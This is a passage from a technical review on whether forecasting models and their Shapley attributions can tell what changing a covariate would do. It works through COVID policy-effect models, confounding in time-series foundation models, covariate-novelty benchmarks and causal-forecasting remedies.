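| XGBoost, Cyprus | Error after removing vaccination | Fell from 24.9% to 23.0% |

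Each of these results describes a particular fitted model or its accuracy, so they don't contradict each other, though they would if we read them as estimates of how well vaccines work. Komodromos and colleagues suggest that vaccination data might not improve a seven-day forecast even if vaccines work, because immunity takes weeks to develop and vaccines prevent severe illness better than they prevent infection.

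### Models built to estimate policy effects

Epidemiologists have also built models whose purpose is to estimate what each measure did. These usually start from the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, and assume that each measure in force reduces it by a fixed fraction r:

R = R without measures × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

We could use such models to check the forecasters' rankings if the models gave stable answers, but they rely on the same data. Suppose R fell from 3 to 0.6 after a country closed its schools and banned events on the same day. The factors by which the two measures changed R must multiply to 0.2. The school closure could have cut R by 80% while the ban did nothing, the reverse could be true, or each could have cut R by about 55%.

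Imperial College London's model of 11 European countries is the best-known case. Using deaths up to early May 2020, it estimated that lockdowns reduced R by 81%, while most other measures appeared to have little effect. The model also included an extra country-specific effect for the last measure introduced in each country. In Sweden, which had no lockdown, the estimated reduction from banning public events was 71%, compared with less than 2% in the other ten countries.

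Critics who reran the published code found that the credit in Sweden moved to whichever measure they defined as last. That definition is a matter of judgment, since Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as the start of the ban. The Imperial researchers had acknowledged that they could not separate the effects of the other measures, because governments introduced those measures close together, but they maintained that they could identify the effect of lockdown.

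*Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner et al., 2021) ranked interventions differently, using data from 41 countries. Limiting gatherings to fewer than ten people, closing schools and universities, and closing high-exposure businesses each had a larger effect than stay-at-home orders, whose effect was modest. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since a lockdown can include closures that this model counts separately.

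*Effect estimates of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2021) compares a model that uses only policy measures, one that uses only mobility and one that uses both. The estimated effects were fragile and depended heavily on the choice of model. We would expect this if the measures work partly by reducing travel, because a model that includes mobility would then attribute some of their effect to it. Anyone deciding whether to give a forecaster both kinds of covariate faces the same choice.

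Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*, tested two leading models and six variants. The Imperial model's results depended considerably on analysis decisions, but models that allow for random variation in transmission gave results they call remarkably robust. They also showed that when measures interact, the estimate for each one is its average additional effect on top of the measures that usually accompanied it in the data. A school closure that did little where everything else was already shut might do much more by itself.

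Estimates that are robust to modelling choices can still share a bias. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to US data and got quite different estimates. Methods that did not compare places with and without a measure tended to overestimate its effect, because people were also changing their behaviour voluntarily.

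Some researchers check robustness systematically, and others ask a question that the data can answer. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* reports 17 sensitivity analyses covering 86 variations, and advises against basing policy on estimates that are highly sensitive to assumptions or confounding. Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, estimate the effect of whole sets of measures over time instead of estimating each measure's effect separately.

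Analysts could use both ideas. They could treat all policy scores as one player in a Shapley calculation, which gives restrictions a single share without an arbitrary split. They could then repeat the calculation with and without mobility, and with each plausible start date for a measure. If the share for restrictions changes substantially, it reflects the analyst's choices as much as the forecaster's reliance on policy.

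## Does an attribution say what changing the covariate would do?

An attribution can match the forecaster exactly, stay the same every time the model is retrained, and still mislead a government about whether to tighten its rules. Governments tighten rules when infections rise, so a faithful attribution can show stricter rules associated with more infections even if the rules reduce them.

### A policy that works but seems to fail

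Let Z be epidemic pressure, meaning everything apart from policy that pushes infections up, such as a new variant or cold weather. The government tightens its rules when pressure rises, but not perfectly:

strictness X = Z + N
case growth = −0.3X + Z

N is noise that is independent of Z and varies as much as Z. Each extra unit of strictness lowers case growth by 0.3, so the policy works.

A forecaster that receives only X learns the average growth at each level of strictness. Z and N contribute equally to X, so half of any rise in X is, on average, a rise in Z. The slope is therefore

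−0.3 + Cov(Z, X)/Var(X) = −0.3 + ½ = +0.2

If strictness is two units above average, its exact Shapley value is +0.4, which makes stricter rules seem to raise cases. More data won't correct this, because +0.2 is the best possible slope for forecasting from X alone. A forecaster that used the true effect, −0.3, would have twice the squared error, so tuning for accuracy favours the slope with the wrong sign.

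If the forecaster also receives the pressure Z, it learns the correct slope of −0.3 on strictness. But analysts usually have only a rough measure of Z. If that measure contains as much noise as signal, the slope is −0.3 + ⅓ ≈ +0.03, so the policy seems to have almost no effect.

This reversal also happens in commercial data. *Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series* (Crasson, Nabet and Lécuyer, 2024) forecasts daily seat sales for passenger trains. Operators raise prices when they expect strong demand, so high prices and high sales go together. For one train, a Temporal Fusion Transformer and LightGBM, a tree method like XGBoost, both forecast demand well at the actual prices. When the researchers raised every price by 30%, both models forecast more sales. Across the test set, 13% of LightGBM's predicted price effects were positive, as were 28% of the Temporal Fusion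 Transformer's. LightGBM, the company's production model, made these errors even though it had the lowest ordinary forecast error of all the models compared.

### The confounding gap

Planners who compare forecasts under two closure schedules are asking a what-if question. Bai measured how much of a foundation model's answer to such questions is association. The audit was preregistered, meaning that Bai fixed the rules for judging the results before running any foundation model. It used simulated series with a control X, an outcome Y and a confounder Z:

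Zₜ = 0.6 Zₜ₋₁ + noise
Xₜ = 0.5 Xₜ₋₁ + α Zₜ₋₁ + noise
Yₜ = 0.5 Yₜ₋₁ + β Xₜ + γ Zₜ₋₁ + noise

The true effect β is 1 in most tests. The constants α and γ set how strongly the confounder affects the control X and the outcome, respectively. When α = 0, X depends only on its own past and chance, as it would in experimental data.

The forecaster receives 512 steps of history and a future path for X. Bai then raises that path by δ, runs the forecaster again and divides the change at the first forecast step by δ. This gives the model's estimate of the effect, from which Bai defines

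confounding gap = average estimate from confounded histories − average estimate from randomized histories

A model that recovers the effect gives the same estimate from both kinds of history, so its gap is zero. Computing the gap doesn't require knowing the true effect. But a model that ignores X also has a gap of zero, so Bai also reports the size of the model's response to X.

Bai compares each model with least squares, ordinary regression fitted to the same history. The size of its gap depends on what the forecaster receives about Z:

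- **Hidden.** The regression uses Yₜ₋₁ and Xₜ but not Z. The omitted term γZₜ₋₁ goes partly into the coefficient on X, which becomes β + γπ. Here π is the coefficient on Xₜ when we regress Zₜ₋₁ on Yₜ₋₁ and Xₜ. The gap is γ × (π in confounded histories − π in randomized ones).
- **Past-only.** The regression includes Z and gets β and γ right, but it has no future values of Z. Bai fills them in from X, using the slope g = Cov(Zₜ₋₁, Xₜ)/Var(Xₜ). Raising X by hand then also raises the assumed Z, so the response is β + γg. In randomized histories g is zero, so the gap is γg.
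- **Known-future.** Both forecasts use the same supplied values of Z, which cancel when we subtract. The response is β and the gap is zero.

In the epidemic example, γ = 1 and g = ½. When Z is hidden or past-only, the gap is ½, the distance between −0.3 and +0.2.

Bai plotted each model's measured gap against the least-squares gap for many values of α and γ. A slope of 1 means the model is as confounded as regression.

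| Forecaster | Slope, Z hidden | Slope, Z past-only | Share of the gap left when Z's future is supplied | Effect reported when the true effect is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 58% | 0.47 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 107% | 0.48 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | does not accept it | 89% | 0.44 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with its covariate layer | 1.26 | 1.62 | 88% | 0.72 |
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.42 |

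No model was less confounded than regression. In the last column, every model received only past values of Z, except TabPFN-TS, which also received future values. Regression with those future values would have estimated an effect of zero.

Regression separates the control's immediate effect from the effect carried over through the previous outcome. Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-2.5 do not separate the two and respond with the long-run association from the first forecast step, which explains most of the slopes' excess over 1. Measured over the whole horizon, the slopes range from 0.64 to 1.58, so the excess depends partly on measuring at the first step. Bai had not anticipated slopes above 1.4 and reports the result as unclassified under the preregistered rules.

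The past-only column is the most relevant to a hotel chain. Analysts often add recent case numbers to a forecaster to try to separate the effect of closures from that of infections. Adding the confounder's past barely changed the average gap, which fell from 0.77 to 0.73 for Chronos-2 and stayed at 0.62 for TiRex-2.

### Missing information or unused information?

With Z hidden, no method can be expected to find the effect of X. Bai tested this with pairs of simulated systems in which X and Y had the same variances and covariance but X had different effects. With Z hidden, regression and the foundation models each gave nearly the same answer for both systems, as they should. When Bai supplied Z's future, regression recovered the whole difference between the two effects, while Chronos-2 recovered 75% and TiRex-2 34%. The foundation models' remaining error therefore comes from not using information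 they were given.

The models fail in different ways. Chronos-2 partly corrects for the confounder, and TabPFN-TS hardly does. In TiRex-2, the confounder's future values reduce the control's influence on the forecast, and the model's estimate from randomized histories falls from 0.97 to 0.63. The networks seem to contain the necessary information. A simple classifier given Chronos-2's internal vectors could distinguish randomized from confounded histories 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

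Linear simulations favour linear regression, so Bai also used tests with curved relationships. *DoTime* (Thumm, Anthony and Chen, 2026) simulates eight causal structures, including one where the treatment has no effect and one where a hidden confounder makes the effect unrecoverable. Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 forecast the level of the outcome better than every other method in Bai's comparison, apart from one given the true answers. But they got the direction of the effect right in 68% and 67% of cases, compared with 77% for a plain regression that didn't correct for confounding.

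Bai then used recordings from two physical devices whose settings a computer varies at random, so the true effects are known. In a small wind tunnel, the control was the load on the intake fan, the confounder was the load on the exhaust fan and the outcome was air pressure. The two loads often drifted together by chance within a window of 576 steps, which confounded that window. Regression behaved as the theory predicts. The responses of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 were only 0.2 to 0.5 times the true effect and didn't vary with the confounding. In a light tunnel, where the control was a red lamp, Chronos-2's response was 0.6 to 0.8 times the true effect. Models can therefore respond too little on real systems, whereas they responded too much in the simulations, and the gap alone is not enough to detect this.

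### Forced engineering systems

In *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, Won (2026) found the same weakness in forecasts of machines and processes driven by an outside input, such as an oscillating beam. Each test gave the forecaster past inputs and outputs and a planned future input. Won then changed the planned input in six ways, such as doubling it or setting it to zero, and compared the predicted change in output with the true change.

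TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS predicted changes less than 0.15 times the size of the true ones on every simulated system. The cause is how they receive covariates by default. TimesFM-2.5, for example, regresses the output on the input at the same moment, but in these systems an input acts with a delay or keeps acting for many steps. A hotel would have the same problem if closures led to cancellations over the following three weeks. When Won added 32 lagged copies of the input as covariates, TimesFM-2.5's responses rose to 0.81–1.08 times the true size, but they still had the wrong shape. The error stayed between 0.40 and 0.87, where 1 is the error of predicting no change.

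Chronos-2 uses the input's history, but its responses, though in the right direction, were only 0.33 to 0.80 times the true size. On a simple oscillator, its error was 0.57 with 8,192 steps of history, while ARX, a classical regression on past inputs and outputs, reached 0.02 with 256 steps. Multiplying the responses by the best constant would only have lowered the error to 0.56, so a planner can't fix these forecasts by scaling up the responses.

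Won also describes a check for real data, where nobody knows the true effect. The analyst replaces the actual future input with the input from another period and measures how much the forecast error rises. The error hardly changed for TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS with default settings, which shows that they ignored the input. If the error rises, the model uses the input, but the effect it predicts may still be wrong.

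Bai's simulations and Won's machines, whose results seem opposite, differ in what drives the control. Won generated the inputs at random, so nothing confounded them. In Bai's randomized histories, Chronos-2 also responded too weakly, with an average estimate of 0.75 across nine settings where the true effect was 1. When a confounder drove the control in the same nine settings, the average estimate rose to 1.72. The model shrinks the effect and adds the confounded association, so the two errors can cancel. If confounding added 0.25 to the 0.75, the estimate would match the true effect despite both errors.

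The results for TimesFM-2.5 are also consistent with each other. A same-moment regression can represent Bai's control, which acts on the outcome within the same step, but not Won's inputs, which act through the machine's memory.

### Policies that the history does not contain

Planners often want to know about a policy they have never tried. Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *CovNovBench*, published in November, call this covariate novelty and define it by comparing each series' future covariate values with its own past ones:

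- Out-of-support means that a numerical covariate leaves its past range, such as a closure index of 1 for a hotel that has only had values up to 0.5.
- In a policy switch, one kind of measure has been in force and the plan introduces another, such as a curfew after a period of closures.
- A policy onset is the first use of any measure after a history without one.

They tested six foundation models without further training on 88,476 series. The series came from a simulator of tumour growth under treatment, German river gauges, real intensive-care records, and intensive-care records with simulated treatments and outcomes. The table shows the errors for Chronos-2, where an error of 1 roughly equals the typical change from one step to the next in the series' past.

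| Future covariate values | Tumour simulator | Rivers | Intensive care, real | Intensive care, simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the past range | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.55 |
| Out-of-support | 0.70 | 1.90 (moderate), 5.41 (extreme) | – | – |
| Policy switch | 1.92 | – | 0.97 | 1.59 |
| Policy onset | 30.83 | – | 1.13 | 2.77 |

Novelty raised the error in 52 of 54 comparisons across the six models. In the tumour simulator, errors at policy onset were 24 to 57 times as large as those for familiar treatments. Averaged over all the policy onsets, the models predicted the direction of the next step correctly only 48% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

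A model that relies on one series' history can hardly predict the effect of a new policy, because a closure flag that has always been 0 contains no information about what closures do. A network trained on many hotels could learn the effect from hotels that closed earlier, but it would also learn the confounding in their data.

The size of the increase should be interpreted with some caution. Pan and colleagues matched most novel cases with familiar ones that had similar treatment histories, but policy onsets have no such match. An untreated tumour may also grow so steadily that the baseline used to scale its error is tiny. When upstream flow exceeds its past range, the river is probably in flood and harder to forecast anyway. The benchmark measures forecast accuracy and doesn't isolate the covariate's effect. Pan and colleagues state that these models produce observational forecasts, which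 need not match what would happen if someone set the treatment.

*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of changing a covariate by imposing covariate effects of known size on simulated series. The simulators cover data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. The history contains events in which the covariates change temporarily. The future contains one more event, which either repeats an earlier one or moves the covariates beyond anything in the history. The skill scores compare each model with a forecast that repeats the last value.

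| Model | Skill, repeated event | Skill, new values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (language model) | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL (time-series foundation model) | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost on the covariates | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression on the covariates | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Most models could forecast a repeated event after a single example, perhaps by copying the earlier response, so good results on familiar schedules are weak evidence that a model has learned how the outcome depends on the covariate. On new covariate values, Claude Opus 4.8's skill rose from 24% to 58% as the number of past events grew.

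Its skill on new values also fell from 75% when events changed one covariate to 19% when they changed five together. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a model can't learn what each of five covariates does from one or two events, and Ashok and colleagues include such cases deliberately. They leave confounded covariates for later work, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can separate an effect from an association.

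### Retraining on randomized series

Since the models learn associations from observed data, one remedy is to train them on data in which nothing drives the control. Bai generated 3,000 synthetic series with α = 0 and trained Chronos-2 on them for 5 to 8 minutes, using its ordinary forecasting loss. The gap shrank by 78% when the model received only past values of Z, and by 82% when it also received future values.

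However, the mean forecast error was 47% higher on 200 hourly series from M4, a forecasting competition. Won got a similar result after training Chronos-2 for 26 minutes on synthetic machines. The model's responses rose to 0.83–0.96 times the true size, but its typical error on M4 series also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89.

Bai traced the extra error to forgetting. Chronos-2 had been trained partly on randomly generated artificial series, and mixing in new series of that kind cut the extra error from 47% to 10%. Bai then also restricted training to a small set of added parameters (low-rank adaptation). Over three training seeds, the two changes together reduced the gap by 52% when the model was given only Z's past and by 61% when it was also given Z's future. The mean forecast error rose by 1.4% and the median by 2.9%. These results met the preregistered target of at least a 50% reduction in the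 gap with no more than a 5% increase in error.

The percentages overstate how much this recipe helps. When only past values of Z were available, it lowered Chronos-2's estimate on confounded histories from 1.72 to 1.46, but the true effect is 1. A good regression gave 1.42, so the repaired model was about as confounded as the regression. When the true effect was zero, the estimate fell only from 0.47 to 0.41.

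The recipe also works poorly when the control lowers the outcome and the confounder raises it, which is the case that matters for epidemic policy. With a true effect of −1, the repair moved the model's estimate from −0.42 to −0.55, and regression gave −0.58. A government relying on the repaired model would see only a little more than half of the benefit. In the wind tunnel the repaired model still responded too weakly, and in the light tunnel it now responded too strongly, at 1.15 to 1.52 times the true effect.

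Remedies that need no training helped less. Won added random noise to the past outputs before forecasting, which cut Chronos-2's error on the simple oscillator from 0.67 to 0.36. In Bai's tests, the same method reduced the gap by only 6% when Z was past-only. Noise seems to help with a weak response but to do little about confounding.

### Models built to estimate effects

Another option is to design the forecaster to estimate the effect from the start. *Causal Forecasting for Pricing* (Schultz, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) does this for the online fashion retailer Zalando, using double machine learning. One model predicts demand without using the planned discount, another predicts the discount, and a third relates the errors in these two predictions.

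The epidemic example shows why this works. The best prediction of strictness from Z is Z itself, which leaves an error of N. The best prediction of case growth from Z is 0.7Z, which leaves an error of −0.3N. Dividing the second error by the first gives −0.3, the true effect. N is the part of the policy that pressure doesn't explain, so it serves as a small natural experiment. The method fails if nobody measured Z, because the errors would then still contain Z.

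Schultz and colleagues simulated 4,500 articles whose prices depended on demand and stock. Under new discounts, their model's forecasts had an average error of 12.4, compared with 16.3 for a transformer that took the discount as an ordinary input. Leaving out the part that predicts discounts raised the error in the estimated effect from 25.0 to 89.1. On Zalando's real data, their model did better when the pricing rule changed and slightly worse when it didn't.

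Crasson and colleagues adapted the same idea to the Temporal Fusion Transformer. Nobody knows the true price effects for real trains, so they estimated them from the jump in sales on days when a price changed, after removing the weekly pattern. This assumes that nothing else shifted demand at that moment. The causal version had a 36% lower root-mean-square error against these estimates (0.122 against 0.191), a measure that gives large mistakes extra weight. The average absolute error was almost the same (0.127 against 0.126), so the gain came from avoiding a few large mistakes. Ordinary forecasts became about 2% worse.

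Epidemics pose a further difficulty because today's rules change next week's infections, which in turn influence later rules. *Time-varying confounding in epidemic intervention evaluations* (2025) explains that simply conditioning on the sequence of policies then gives biased estimates. A standard remedy, the g-formula, averages over the infections that would develop under the chosen policy schedule, but it still requires data on whatever drove the policy decisions.

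Thumm and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, one trained on simulated interventions and one on simulated observations. The network trained on interventions predicted the direction of effects better for every causal structure and training seed. This supports the view that the training data, more than the architecture, determine whether a forecaster can answer what-if questions.

### When describing the model is enough

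Defenders of attribution reply that they never claimed to measure what a policy does. Kechyn disclaims any causal reading of the shares in his sales study, and Janzing and colleagues consider interventions on a program's inputs, not on the world. The defence is sound, and no experiment in this section shows that an attribution misdescribed its model. In the epidemic example, the share of +0.4 for strictness correctly describes the forecaster.

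Sarpong and Commey list misreadings of attributions they found in published papers, such as the claim that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution. This claim is wrong even as a description of the model. When strictness is two units above average, its attribution is +0.4, but raising it by one more unit changes the forecast by only +0.2.

Some researchers want to build causal knowledge into the attribution. If stay-at-home orders work by reducing mobility and the network uses only mobility, Shapley values with marginal replacement give the orders a share of zero. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticizes these values for representing only direct effects, and proposes a version that includes the orders' effect on the forecast through mobility. *Null importance* (2026) argues that the meaning of a zero share depends entirely on how the analyst defines a coalition's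 value.

These causal versions still can't correct a confounded forecaster. They compute how the inputs would change if someone set the policy, then feed those inputs to the same model. If the only input is strictness and the model computes 0.2 × strictness, setting strictness by hand still raises the output by 0.2 per unit. The analyst also has to supply the causal relationships among the inputs, which are often in dispute.

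An attribution that only describes the model is enough when the question is about the model. For example, an engineer who wants to know why yesterday's forecast was too high needs the shares that the model actually used. It is also enough for someone planning staff levels while the government keeps setting policy as before. Strictness is then a useful signal of epidemic pressure, and the slope of +0.2 gives better forecasts than the true effect would.

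An attribution is not enough when the user intends to choose the covariate, because that choice breaks the link between strictness and pressure on which the slope depends. It is still useful as a warning. If a forecaster attributes higher infections to strict rules, or higher sales to high prices, planners have good reason not to use it for comparing schedules. An attribution with the expected sign doesn't show that the forecaster is suitable for that comparison, since confounding can also exaggerate a real effect or invent one.

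A hotel chain that wants to know the effect of its prices can vary them at random across some hotels for a few weeks. The resulting history then has the same property as Bai's simulations with α = 0. Nobody can randomize closures this way, so a chain that wants to know their effect needs data on why governments closed things as well as when.
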